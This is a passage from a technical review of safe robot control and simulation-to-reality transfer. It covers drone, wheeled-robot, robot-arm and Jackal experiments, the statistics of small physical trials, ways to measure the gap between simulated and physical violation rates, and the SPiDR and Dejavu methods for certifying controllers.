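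*A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition at a 2022 robotics conference in which entrants used safe-control-gym to develop controllers that could fly a real, palm-sized quadrotor through a series of gates. An attempt succeeded only if the drone hit nothing, stayed inside the arena and received only feasible commands. A Vicon motion capture system tracked the drone. The organisers first checked their simulator by flying seven test controllers 30 times each, and found that the real and simulated paths differed by less than 5 cm on average.

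They then compared ten simulated and ten real flights for each of the three finalists and concluded that safety had transferred well, because the real paths resembled the simulated ones. They do not report how many real flights involved a collision or other violation. Similar paths are only indirect evidence of safety, since an error of a few centimetres near a gate can cause a crash. The simulation results are clearer for one finalist, Ekuflie, whose controller collided in 2% of 100 runs at the hardest level and violated other constraints in 4%.

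The real flights revealed a timing problem. Ekuflie's controller took 10 to 11.5 seconds to finish the course in simulation but about 21 seconds in reality, probably because its calculations could not keep up with the drone. The simulator had not limited the time for these calculations. The competition provides little evidence about learned controllers because the finalists relied mainly on conventional planning. One finalist used a neural network, but only to estimate the drone's mass.

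The experiment by Hsu and colleagues counted collisions directly. Their robot used a camera to cross ten furnished rooms in a university building. One learned controller headed for the target, and a learned backup took over when it predicted that the robot would get too close to an obstacle. The team trained both in simulation, then refined the main controller in 1,000 more realistic simulated rooms. They compared this system with two others. SQRL replaces commands that seem too likely to cause a collision, while the other has no separate safety mechanism. Each system made three runs in every room:

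| System | Reached the target | Did not finish | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| With learned backup | 23 | 3 | 4 |
| SQRL | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| No safety mechanism | 13 | 0 | 17 |

The backup system clearly beat the one with no safety mechanism, but its lead over SQRL is less certain. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.13 for its 4 collisions against SQRL's 10, and even that assumes three runs in the same room are independent.

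All three unfinished runs happened in one room, where the backup kept steering the robot away from the centre. With a less cautious threshold, the robot reached the target there.

The training method also had a mathematical guarantee that the robot would avoid collisions in at least 70.8% of runs in similar rooms. The robot avoided collisions in 87% of 30 runs, but the 95% interval extends from 70% to 95%, so the result is consistent with the guarantee but does not confirm it. The team also chose the ten rooms for their similarity to the simulated ones, not at random.

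In *Safe CoR*, Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2024) test a method in Safety Gym, in MetaDrive and on a physical robot. The method adds demonstrations from two experts to existing training methods, one that seeks reward and one that puts safety first. It gives the controller a small bonus for resembling the reward-seeking expert, and adds a small cost for the same resemblance so that the controller doesn't follow that expert into danger.

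In Safety Gym's Goal task, Safe CoR reduced the number of violations during training for all five methods tested, though CPO's final cost remained above the limit of 25. In MetaDrive, it cut the OffTRC method's violations from 23.3 to 8.9 per 1,000-step episode, with almost no change in success rate. But the success rate of another method, SDAC, fell from 17% to 2%.

The team then trained controllers in a simulator of the Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot, and ran them on the real machine. The task resembled Safety Gym's Goal task, and the cost limit was again 25 per 1,000 steps:

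| Method | Cost in simulation | Cost on the robot | Violations in simulation | Violations on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDAC | 26.3 | 112.5 | 6.6 | 348.7 |
| SDAC with Safe CoR | 23.2 | 58.1 | 2.4 | 40.7 |
| CPO | 17.8 | 36.2 | 2.0 | 19.3 |
| CPO with Safe CoR | 12.9 | 12.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| OffTRC | 18.0 | 16.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| OffTRC with Safe CoR | 14.5 | 17.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

CPO met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it on the robot, as did SDAC with Safe CoR. The paper's headline figures for the Jackal, a 39% improvement in performance and an 88% reduction in violations, match only the SDAC results. Even with Safe CoR, SDAC had more than twice the permitted cost. OffTRC had no violations on the robot with or without Safe CoR.

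The zero violation averages on the robot should be interpreted cautiously, because Kwon and colleagues do not say how many physical episodes they ran or how they detected violations. The three non-zero averages on the robot are all multiples of one third, which is consistent with one episode for each of three training seeds. If so, each zero comes from only three episodes, and at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a controller that commits violations in up to 63% of episodes. All six controllers also earned more reward on the robot than in simulation, so the physical course may have been easier.

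### Physical trials in 2025 and 2026

Physical tests have since become larger and more careful, particularly for robot arms, but most measure whether the robot completes its task. *Rho* (2026) tests a model that controls two-armed robots from camera images and written instructions. In one set of experiments, the team ran it and two rival models from the same 30 starting positions on each of five tasks, such as inserting a plug and stacking tumblers. Rho succeeded in 80% of its 150 runs, compared with 50% and 47% for its rivals. The results do not count excessive force, collisions or damage separately.

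Such counts would take little extra work. One of *Rho*'s other tasks is to put a tray of tools into a toolbox without spilling them, so an evaluator could record every spill, including those in failed attempts. The yes-or-no questions in the robot-arm study could also cover contact with the table, dropped objects and emergency stops. The evaluator would still need the task results to spot robots that avoid violations by not moving, as one controller did in 89 of 200 runs of a simulated task in that study.

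Some recent work on safety constraints has also included tests on physical robots. Mestres and colleagues ran their humanoid and drone controllers on real robots, and Balaji and colleagues measured damage in a small trial with a real arm. Larger trials could combine safety measures such as damage with the blinded, matched comparisons now used to evaluate task success.

### When ten clean trials are not enough

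Suppose controller A collides in 2% of runs and controller B in 10%, and a tester runs each ten times past the same obstacles. A has an 82% chance of ten runs without a collision and B has a 35% chance (0.9^10), so more than a quarter of the time both records will be clean and the tester will have no evidence of the fivefold difference between them.

One or two collisions would not be enough to show that controllers A and B differ in collision rate. If A had none in ten runs, B would need five in ten for Fisher's exact test to give a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

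With enough trials, a tester could tell the two controllers apart. Detecting a difference between rates of 2% and 10% four times out of five takes about 134 runs of each controller. At five minutes per run, including the reset, testing both takes about 22 hours. The runs should also cover many layouts. Similarly, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that the number of objects matters more than the number of runs for claims that a robot can handle new objects.

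A harder test can distinguish two controllers in fewer runs. If the tester narrows the gaps between obstacles until A collides in 10% of runs and B in 50%, the same formula gives about 17 runs of each, though it slightly underestimates the number needed when samples are small. *Rho* includes a test of this kind, with three runs from each of ten difficult starting positions. Extra training raised the number of successful test-tube assemblies from 9 to 21 out of 30. However, the extra training used those same ten positions, so the result does not show how the robot would handle other difficult ones. A harder test also can't show how often either controller would collide in ordinary use, and the controller that is safer in narrow gaps may not be safer elsewhere.

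The tester could also record how close each run came to a collision. If A passes the obstacles at an average distance of 30 cm and B at 12 cm, each with a standard deviation of 10 cm, ten runs of each would almost certainly reveal the difference, even if neither controller touched anything. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gives a similar example for task success, where establishing a difference takes 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 with a continuous score. As with any near-miss measure, the tester would first have to check that small clearances lead to collisions.

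## Measuring the gap between simulated and physical results

Physical runs are slow and can damage the machine, so most testers want to gather the bulk of their evidence in simulation. To rely on that evidence, they need to know how far simulated results differ from physical ones, a difference researchers call the sim-to-real gap. A tester measures this gap by running the same finished controller on matching tests in the simulator and on the machine.

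### Where the gap comes from

| Source | Example | How to isolate it in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Real tyres grip less than simulated ones | Change only the grip, to a value measured on the real car |
| Sensing | Real range readings are noisy or missing | Add recorded sensor errors and change nothing else |
| Delay | The motors respond 100 ms after a command | Hold back each command by the measured delay |
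| Other agents | Real pedestrians hesitate and simulated ones don't | Replay the recorded paths of real pedestrians |
| Detection of violations | A bumper switch misses contacts that the simulator records | Rescore the same simulated runs with the physical detection rule |

To find out how much one source matters, the tester changes it alone and reruns the same controller on the same scenarios. In this invented example, a car touches an obstacle in 2% of simulated runs and 18% of physical ones:

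| Test | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Original simulator | 2% |
| With measured tyre grip | 3% |
| With recorded sensor errors | 5% |
| With measured delay | 9% |
| With all three | 16% |
| Physical car | 18% |

Delay has the largest effect on its own. The three separate increases add up to 11 points, which would give a rate of 13%, but making all three changes at once gives 16%. The effects make each other worse because a car that notices an obstacle late and then responds late has very little room left to avoid it. The tester should therefore also start from the combined version and remove one effect at a time. The remaining two points of the gap between simulation and the physical car could come from other agents, detection, something nobody has modelled, or chance.

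A tester can check the effect of the detection method without new runs, because detection doesn't affect what the car does. If motion capture takes 30 readings per second on the real car, the tester can keep only 30 positions per second from the simulated log and count the contacts again. If the simulated contact rate then falls from 5% to 4%, the physical method is probably missing some real contacts too.

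Replayed pedestrians follow their recorded paths even if the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, so the replay is a fair test only while the simulated car behaves much as the real one did.

Testers can also isolate some sources of the gap on the hardware. For example, they can give the robot its position from motion capture instead of letting it estimate its position itself. If violations then become rarer, errors in the estimate were causing some of them.

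### Three measures of the gap

Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios once in the simulator and once on the machine:

| | Physical violation | No physical violation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated violation | 4 | 3 |
| No simulated violation | 14 | 79 |

The paired difference in violation rate is the physical rate minus the simulated one, here 18% − 7% = 11 percentage points. It depends only on the scenarios where the two results differ. If *b* scenarios have a violation only on the machine and *c* only in the simulator, then over *n* scenarios

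$$\text{difference} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With *b* = 14 and *c* = 3, the standard error is about 4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 19 points.

Agreement on individual tests shows whether the simulator finds the right scenarios. Here the simulated and physical results match in 83 of 100 scenarios, but a simulator that never produced a violation would match in 82. Two other figures are more useful. The simulator predicted 4 of the 18 physical violations (22%), and 4 of its 7 violations also happened on the physical platform (57%). A tester who used it to choose scenarios for a physical trial would have left out 14 that led to violations.

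The tester should repeat some scenarios, as when comparing two simulators, to see how much of the disagreement between simulated and physical results comes from chance. If a robot hits an obstacle in half of its physical attempts at one scenario, no simulator can correctly predict the outcome of a single attempt more than half the time.

The correlation of scores across controllers shows whether controllers that do well in simulation also do well on the machine. If controller *i* scores $s_i$ in simulation and $p_i$ on the machine, with averages $\bar s$ and $\bar p$, the usual (Pearson) correlation is

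$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}}$$

A value of 1 means that the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line, but the scores themselves can be far apart. In this invented example, the simulator understates every violation rate by a factor of ten:

| Controller | Simulated violation rate | Physical violation rate |
|---|---|---|
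| A | 0.2% | 2% |
| B | 0.4% | 4% |
| C | 0.8% | 8% |
| D | 1.2% | 12% |
| E | 2.0% | 20% |

The simulated and physical violation rates have a correlation of 1 and rank the controllers in the same order, so the simulator is a good guide to which controller is safest. But its rates are ten times too low, which makes it unreliable for judging whether any controller is safe enough. If the rule allows violations in at most 1% of runs, A, B and C pass in simulation and none passes on the machine. Multiplying the simulated rates by ten would fix this, but finding that factor requires the physical results, and it may be different for the next controller.

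Kwon and colleagues' experiment with the Jackal robot had a similar result. The six controllers' average costs in simulation and on the robot had a correlation of 0.92, but the overall average was 18.8 in simulation and 42.2 on the robot.

Pooling results from several tasks can also make the correlation misleadingly high. Suppose controller A succeeds in 90% of simulated runs and 80% of physical runs of an easy task, while controller B succeeds in 80% and 90%. On a hard task, A succeeds in 20% of simulated runs and 10% of physical runs, and B in 10% and 20%. The simulator ranks the controllers wrongly on both tasks, yet the correlation over the four pairs is 0.96 because success rates are much lower on the hard task in both settings. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, pools 16 combinations of method and task in this way, but also measures ranking errors within each task.

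That measure is the mean maximum rank violation. *SimFoundry* (2026) calculates it by finding, for each controller, the largest difference in physical score between it and any controller that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averaging those differences. The result is 10 points in the two-task example. The measure barely rises when the simulator swaps two controllers that perform almost equally on the machine, which *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) describes as its advantage over an ordinary rank correlation. For controllers A to E it is zero, so it too does not reflect the tenfold error. It is therefore useful to report the average difference between simulated and physical success rates as well, as *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) does for surgical robot controllers.

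### Paired tests of a wheeled robot and a small car

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested whether controllers that navigate well in simulation also navigate well in a real room. They set up cardboard obstacles in three layouts, scanned each layout in 3D and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. Each of nine learned controllers then drove a small wheeled robot along five routes per layout, three times per route in the room and three times in the simulator. That made 810 runs, and the physical half took about 40 hours. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 cm of its goal.

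With the settings from a 2019 navigation contest, nearly all the controllers succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates varied widely in the real room, and the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. One reason was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them. The controllers had learned to use this to cut corners, but the real robot stopped when its bumper touched something.

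The team then tested the simulator with sliding on and off and with 11 levels of noise in the robot's movements. The correlation rose to its highest value, 0.844, with sliding off and no noise. The noise model came from measurements of this type of robot, so a change that seems to make a simulator more realistic can still make its predictions worse. With only nine controllers, the 95% interval around 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97.

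The results measure task success rather than constraint violations. The team ended a run only after 40 collisions, so a robot could hit the walls 30 times, reach the goal, and still count as successful.

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) measured violations by a one-sixteenth-scale electric car and its digital twin, using the same three lane-keeping networks that Biagiola and colleagues later tested. A violation meant moving more than half the track's width from its centre. The team matched the simulated camera to the real one and calibrated the steering. After that, the steering commands of the simulated and physical cars were statistically indistinguishable, but their positions on the track were not, so comparing commands alone would have missed the gap.

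The team also ran 642 tests with altered camera images. Corrupted images caused more failures, and more severe ones, on the physical car than in simulation. Adversarial images, which contain changes designed to mislead the network, caused more failures in simulation than on the physical car. Averaging the two kinds of test could make the gap look small because the errors partly cancel.

Some of this gap may come from how violations were detected. The simulator gave the car's exact position, but the physical car had no position sensor, so Stocco and colleagues trained another network to estimate its position from the camera images. An error in that estimate could lead them to record a false violation or miss a real one.

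### Paired tests of robot arms

Most recent paired studies concern robot arms, and most measure task success. An earlier study, *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), shows how much the choice of simulated test matters. Success on a general-purpose simulated benchmark correlated at −0.475 with success on real robots, so the better performers in simulation tended to do worse in reality. When the researchers built simulated tests that resembled the physical set-up, the correlation was 0.895.

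Later simulators were designed for this kind of match. *PolaRiS* (2025) pairs six real scenes with simulated copies and runs each controller 20 times in every real scene. It reports a closer match to the physical results than existing simulated tests achieve. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), four types of controller attempted four tasks, such as grasping a mug, from 20 starting configurations. Simulated and physical scores correlated strongly on every task, though the simulated scores were slightly higher. The comparison included half-trained versions of the controllers, which makes a high correlation easier to get because it is easier to tell a half-trained controller from a finished one than to tell two good ones apart.

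Running the same test in simulation and on a physical robot remains hard to arrange. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) builds simulated scenes from videos of robots and compares them with physical results on only one task, placing a carrot on a plate. Physically copying the other scenes, including their textures and camera angles, would have been very difficult. On the carrot task, two controllers succeeded in both settings and one failed in both.

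None of these studies shows whether simulation predicts violations on physical platforms. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Its benchmark gives each household task its own safety rules, such as not dropping or toppling anything, and a program checks the rules at every step of a simulated run. Three controllers attempted two tasks both in simulation and on a physical arm: taking an object from among crowded tableware, and opening a drawer while keeping its path clear. In each setting, each controller attempted each task 30 times in the usual scene and 30 times in scenes where the target had a new appearance or the objects were in new places.

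The correlation between simulated and physical results was 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for success without a violation. For the violation rate it was 0.09. Adding up the published counts for the three controllers shows where the simulator went wrong:

| Task and scene | Violations in simulation | Violations on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Tableware, usual | 0 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Tableware, changed | 0 of 90 | 53 of 90 |
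| Drawer, usual | 27 of 90 | 29 of 90 |
| Drawer, changed | 19 of 90 | 37 of 90 |
| Total | 46 of 360 (13%) | 123 of 360 (34%) |

In the usual scenes, the violation rates were close, at 15% in simulation and 18% on the robot, but in the changed scenes they were 11% and 50%. The ranking of the controllers was also reversed in the changed drawer scenes, where they had 4, 6 and 9 violations in simulation and 19, 14 and 4 on the robot.

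More simulated runs would not have revealed the problem. In the main benchmark, controllers built on the same three models had no violations in 2,475 simulated runs of tableware tasks. If those runs are treated as independent tests, they give an upper limit of about 0.12% on the violation probability, but that limit applies only in the simulator.

The correlation of 0.09 is uncertain because it rests on 12 pairs of rates, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.6. The physical test used only one scene per task, and the team matched it to the simulation only approximately. A person judged the physical runs, while a program judged the simulated ones. Having the same person judge videos of the simulated runs would show how much of the gap comes from scoring. Scoring is unlikely to explain all of it, since that person recorded 4 violations in the usual tableware scenes and 53 in the changed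 ones.

### Domain randomisation and SPiDR

Domain randomisation is meant to make a controller tolerate the differences between simulation and the physical machine. Before training, an engineer chooses a range for each uncertain property, such as the robot's mass or motor strength, and each simulated run draws new values from those ranges. A controller that works across all of them is more likely to work on the real machine.

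The usual safety requirement is that the cost averaged over all these simulators stays within the limit. The average can meet the limit even when the cost in one simulator is dangerously high. If the cost is 10 in nine simulators and 100 in a tenth, the average is 19, which meets a limit of 25, but a real machine that resembles the tenth simulator would have a cost of 100.

Wider ranges don't always help. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained controllers for a simulated race car and widened the range of its throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The controllers still broke the cost limit when moved to a more realistic simulation of the car.

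Their own method, SPiDR, adds a cost wherever the simulators disagree about what will happen next:

1. Draw many sets of physical properties from the chosen ranges, and run the controller in a simulator with each set.
2. At every step, give the current state *s* and command *a* to *n* further simulators with other properties, and record the next state that each one predicts.
3. Measure the disagreement $v(s,a)$ by calculating the variance of the predictions for each part of the state, such as a position or speed, and adding these variances together.
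4. Add the disagreement to the ordinary cost *c*, multiplied by a weight λ:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\,v(s,a)$$

5. Train with any constrained method, such as one that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, so that the average total of this larger cost stays within the limit.

Suppose five simulators predict a car's sideways position after a slow turn as 8, 10, 10, 10 and 12 cm. The variance is 0.00016 m², so at λ = 50 the extra penalty is 0.008. After a fast turn they predict 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 cm. The variance is 0.02 m² and the extra penalty is 1, as large as the penalty for a typical violation. The controller therefore learns to turn more slowly, even if the car hits nothing in any of the simulators.

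The method comes with a guarantee that the real machine's expected cost will meet the limit. It assumes that in every situation the added cost is at least as large as the harm that the simulators' errors could do:

$$\lambda\,v(s,a) \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{\xi} D_{\xi}(s,a)$$

Here $D_\xi$ is the distance between the next states predicted by simulator ξ and the real machine's next states, *L* is how sharply the expected future cost can change between nearby states, and γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 the fraction equals 99*L*, so even small errors require a large penalty.

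This assumption can't be checked from simulation alone, because $D_\xi$ depends on the real machine. As and colleagues show that disagreement between the simulators can be used in place of the error if the real machine behaves much like their average and a few technical conditions hold. Even then, their error bound includes a term for the remaining mismatch, which disagreement does not measure. Simulators that all leave out the same effect, such as a loose wheel, can agree and still be wrong. The guarantee also applies to average discounted cost, so it permits some violations.

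The hardware tests used a remote-controlled race car on a course with fixed obstacles and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. On the Go1, the cost was 1 at any step when a joint entered the outer 25% of its range, because the robot's legs can hit each other there. One reason As and colleagues chose this constraint is that the robot measures its joint positions reliably, which keeps the detection gap small. Each controller ran five trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

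SPiDR met the cost limit on both machines. Plain domain randomisation exceeded it on both by a wide margin, although its controllers had met it in simulation. SPiDR's extra caution did not reduce performance much, and it improved performance on the car, where the controllers trained with plain domain randomisation often drove past the target. Under a third method, RAMU, the Go1 followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. RAMU had trained without domain randomisation, however, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of SPiDR's penalty.

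A simpler remedy is to train with a stricter limit to leave a margin for the gap. On the race car, the team lowered the training limit to 7.5 and then to 0, but the physical car still exceeded the real limit both times. Training with a limit of 0 had not produced a controller that met that limit even in simulation. A stricter limit also requires the same extra caution everywhere, even in situations that the simulators predict well.

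With five or ten trials per controller, these results support a large difference in average cost but can't show that serious violations are rare. The choice of λ further complicates the results, because the team recommends starting with a large λ on the real machine and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit. Only the first deployment can be a fair test of a controller trained only in simulation, since hardware results help to choose the controllers used in later ones.

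### Will a tuned simulator work for a new controller?

Choosing a simulator's settings to match physical results can exaggerate how well it predicts new ones. Kadian and colleagues compared 22 combinations of settings and kept the one that best matched the physical results of nine controllers. They reported the improved correlation, 0.844, for those same controllers in the same room. If all 22 combinations had been unrelated to physical performance and their results had been independent, the best would still typically have reached a correlation of about 0.64 by luck. The improvement is unlikely to be only luck, because the chosen settings stopped simulated robots from sliding along walls, which real robots don't do. But 0.844 is probably too optimistic for a tenth controller or another building.

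Tuning can also make a simulator match a physical trial without correctly modelling the cause of the gap. Suppose a real car travelling at 2 m/s stops 20 cm further on than the simulated one. Adding a 100 ms braking delay to the simulator would reproduce this result, but so would weakening the simulated brakes, and the trial alone cannot show which change is right. At 4 m/s, the delay would add 40 cm to the stopping distance, while the weaker brakes would add 80 cm because their effect grows with the square of speed.

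A team can address this objection by testing the tuned simulator on controllers and conditions that were not used for tuning. A team with six controllers and five conditions could tune the simulator on four controllers in three conditions, then fix the settings and record the simulator's predicted violation rate for each of the 18 remaining combinations before running their physical trials. In four of those combinations, both the controller and the condition are new. These four are the hardest test and the closest to how the team will use the simulator later.

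Some of the held-back controllers should come from a different training method. Controllers trained by the same method with different seeds may behave similarly, while one trained by a new method can encounter a simulator flaw that none of the earlier controllers did. If all nine of Kadian and colleagues' controllers had kept well away from walls, the physical trials would not have exposed the sliding, and the first controller to cut a corner would have looked better in the simulator than it was.

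Checking a simulator under new conditions is just as important. Peng, Wang and colleagues found a large gap between simulated and physical results only in changed scenes, so someone who had checked their simulator only in the usual scenes might have trusted its violation rates.

A simulator that has passed a check against physical results can become a less reliable guide once developers start choosing controllers by their simulated scores, because they tend to pick those that benefit from the simulator's remaining errors. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to turn better simulated scores into better real performance. Its tests use many generated scenes so that controllers are less likely to fit the quirks of any one scene. Testers also need new physical trials from time to time, because any result used to adjust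 the simulator can no longer serve as an independent check on it.

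## Deciding from limited physical data whether a controller may run

Suppose a warehouse robot has worked within its cost limit for a year, and its developers have trained a faster controller in simulation, where it also meets the limit. Violation rates on a physical machine can be several times those in a simulator, so the developers want physical evidence. Letting the new controller drive would provide it, but if the controller is unsafe, the trial will cause the violations that the developers want to avoid. Cautious training methods such as SPiDR make such violations less likely, but they can't show whether a particular controller is safe on a particular robot.

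*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) proposes a test called Dejavu that estimates a new controller's cost from recordings of the old one, so it needs no physical runs of the new controller.

### Estimating cost from another controller's runs

The estimate uses importance weighting, which counts a recorded event more heavily if the new controller is more likely than the old one to cause it. Suppose the old controller turns right at a junction 20% of the time and the new one would turn right 50% of the time. Turning right always has a cost of 1, and turning left has none. The old controller turns right in about 20 of 100 recorded runs, and each of these counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. The weighted total is about 50, or 0.5 per run, which is the new controller's expected cost.

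Over many steps, the ratios multiply. The weight at step *t* is

$$w_t = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that a controller gives command $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. The robot's physics don't appear in this formula, because both controllers would face the same tyres, delays and floor. The simulator doesn't appear either, so a poor simulator can't make the estimate wrong. It can only produce new controllers that fail the test or need more data to pass.

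The test has five steps:

1. Train the new controller in simulation and freeze it.
2. Record runs of the old controller on the machine, including the probability of each command and the cost at each step.
3. Calculate a weighted cost *X* for each run, with no weight allowed to exceed a cap $w_{\max}$:

$$X = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \min(w_t, w_{\max})\, c_t$$

4. After each batch of runs, calculate an upper bound *U* on the average of *X*.
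5. Deploy the new controller if $U + r \le d$. Otherwise, record more runs, up to a maximum set in advance.

Here *H* is the number of steps in a run, *γ* the discount factor and *d* the cost limit. The allowance *r* covers any cost after the recording ends. If the cost per step is at most 1, $r = \gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$.

Because the tester checks this bound after every batch, Dejavu calculates it with a betting score, similar to the running score that Snyder and colleagues use to compare controllers. Let *W* be the largest value that *X* can take, and let $Y = X/W$, so that *Y* lies between 0 and 1. For each possible average *m*, a score starts at 1 and changes after every run:

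$$K_n(m) = K_{n-1}(m)\,\bigl(1 + \lambda_n\,(m - Y_n)\bigr)$$

The tester chooses the bet $\lambda_n$ before seeing run *n*. If the true average of *Y* is *m* or higher, the probability that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. At a test level α of 0.05, a score of 20 therefore rules out *m* and every higher average. The bound *U* is *W* times the largest average that the data have not ruled out. This bound holds simultaneously for every number of runs, so the tester can stop at any time.

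The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| The cost per step never exceeds a known maximum | *Y* can exceed 1, and the bound no longer holds |
| No weight exceeds the cap | Capping removes some of the cost, so the new controller looks safer than it is |
| Nobody used the old controller's recordings or test results to train or choose the new one | The new controller may look safe only on those recordings |
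| The first controller in use is safe | The recorded runs themselves break the limit |
| Runs are independent, and the machine and its surroundings don't change | The recordings describe conditions that no longer apply |

The third assumption is easy to break by accident. If one controller fails the test and an engineer responds by making the next one more cautious, the engineer has broken the assumption by using a test result.

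Developers usually test many controllers over a machine's life, and a 5% risk of wrongly passing each one adds up. Dejavu instead divides a fixed total risk among the tests. Half of it goes to the controllers tested against the first old controller, a sixth to those tested against its replacement, then a twelfth, and so on, with the shares summing to the total. When a controller passes, the risk assigned to its test carries over to later tests. The probability that any controller ever deployed breaks the limit stays below the chosen total, however many tests follow.

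### How many recorded runs it takes

Suppose the cost is at most 1 per step, the discount factor is 0.99, each run lasts 500 steps, the weight cap is 10, the cost limit is 25 and the test level is 0.05. Then

$$W = 10 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{500}}{0.01} \approx 993, \qquad r \approx 0.66, \qquad \frac{d - r}{W} \approx 0.0245$$

The new controller passes once the data rule out an average *Y* of 0.0245. In the best case, no recorded run contains any cost. The largest valid bet then multiplies the score by 1/(1 − 0.0245), or about 1.025, after each run, so the score reaches 20 after 121 runs. The zero-failure bound for a probability of 0.0245 also gives 121 runs.

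In practice, the test needs about twice as many runs. With the largest valid bet, a single run with *Y* = 1 would permanently reduce the score to zero, so Tangri and Calliess allow bets of only half that size. Even if the recordings show no violations, the test then takes 241 runs. Their formula puts the expected number of runs at 405 or more if the weighted cost averages 10, and at 1,337 or more if it averages 20. A controller close to the limit therefore takes many runs to approve, and one over the limit should almost never pass.

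The weight cap is the main reason so many runs are needed. If the new controller drove the robot itself, every weight would be 1 and the same calculation would require only 11 clean runs. Dejavu replaces 11 runs that might be dangerous with at least 121 that should be safe. This works well for a robot already in daily use, since its normal work produces the recordings, but poorly for a prototype, which would have to make the runs just to collect data.

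Strict limits need far more data. A tester could not certify a limit of 0.05 with 500-step recordings, because the allowance *r* alone is 0.66. With 1,000-step recordings, it would take about 65,600 clean runs. The tester could reduce this number by assigning a cost of 1 to each run's first violation and ignoring discounting and later costs. No run could then score more than the weight cap of 10. The tester would need 598 clean recordings to show that at most 5% of runs contain a violation, compared with 59 clean runs of the new controller itself.

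### Results on three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu entirely in simulation. For each task, they trained the controllers in one simulator and used a second one, with different settings, in place of the real machine. The tasks were a running robot with a speed limit, the Goal task with the Point robot, and a small frozen-lake grid with icy tiles to avoid. In the first two, the second simulator's motors were 10% to 30% stronger, and in Goal they also responded one step late. In the lake task, moves succeeded less often in the second simulator than in the first.

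The team compared four methods, each with 20 training seeds. HCPI, an older method, also tests new controllers on recordings of the old one, but trains them on some of those recordings instead of in simulation:

| Method | Where it trains | Test before deployment | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | The stand-in for the real machine | None | Often broke the limit | Highest |
| SPiDR | Simulation | None | Safe on all three tasks | Lower than Dejavu |
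| HCPI | Recordings from the stand-in | Yes | Safe on all three tasks | Hardly improved |
| Dejavu | Simulation | Yes | Within its guarantee on all three tasks | Highest of the safe methods |

SPiDR used no data from the stand-ins during training, but the team tuned its penalty on several seeds of each one. Dejavu did not need such tuning.

The guarantee allowed up to a 10% chance that a sequence of deployments would include an unsafe controller. Twenty seeds are too few to check this closely, since even 20 sequences with no unsafe controller would be compatible with a failure probability of 14%.

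One of the assumptions also failed in the experiments. The average weight after capping should be 1 if the cap never takes effect. It was 0.98 on the lake and 0.92 in Goal, but 0.80 for the running robot. If it were 0.80 at every step, and all the missing weight belonged to steps with a cost of 1, the test would understate the cost by about 20, when the limit was 5. The true error was probably much smaller, because the controllers turned out to be safe, but the formal guarantee did not strictly apply.

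Dejavu also used a lot of data. On the running task, the whole sequence of tests took an average of 9.57 million steps. A physical robot that acts ten times a second would need 11 days of continuous operation to record that many. Tangri and Calliess describe the amount of data the method needs as its main limitation.

### When the recordings can't answer the question

Small differences between the controllers can have a large effect on the weights over a long run. Suppose both controllers add the same amount of random variation to each steering command, but the new one's average command is always shifted by 0.14 standard deviations. After 500 steps, the typical weight is below 0.01, while a few runs have enormous weights. Capping the weights at 10 removes most of what those few runs contribute and lowers the average weight from 1 to about 0.3, so the estimate leaves out much of the new controller's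 cost. A tester should therefore check the average weight before trusting a pass.

The training method keeps the weights near 1 by penalising the new controller for acting differently from the old one. Developers then have to make a large change in small steps and test each one. A new controller that takes a completely different route can't pass this way, even if it is safer.

Deterministic controllers, which always give the same command in the same situation, are an extreme case. If the old controller always steers 10° and the new one would steer 11°, the recordings contain no example of what happens at 11°. A careless calculation would give every recorded run a weight of zero, producing an estimated cost of zero for the new controller. The old controller must therefore vary its commands at random while it works, which may be unwelcome on a heavy machine. The result also applies only to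 the new controller as tested, so it no longer holds if the developers switch off that controller's randomness before deployment.

A pass can also become invalid if the surroundings change. Recordings from a dry summer don't show how the new controller would brake on ice, and recordings from an empty warehouse don't show how it would behave around workers. Tangri and Calliess assume fixed conditions and leave gradual change to future work.

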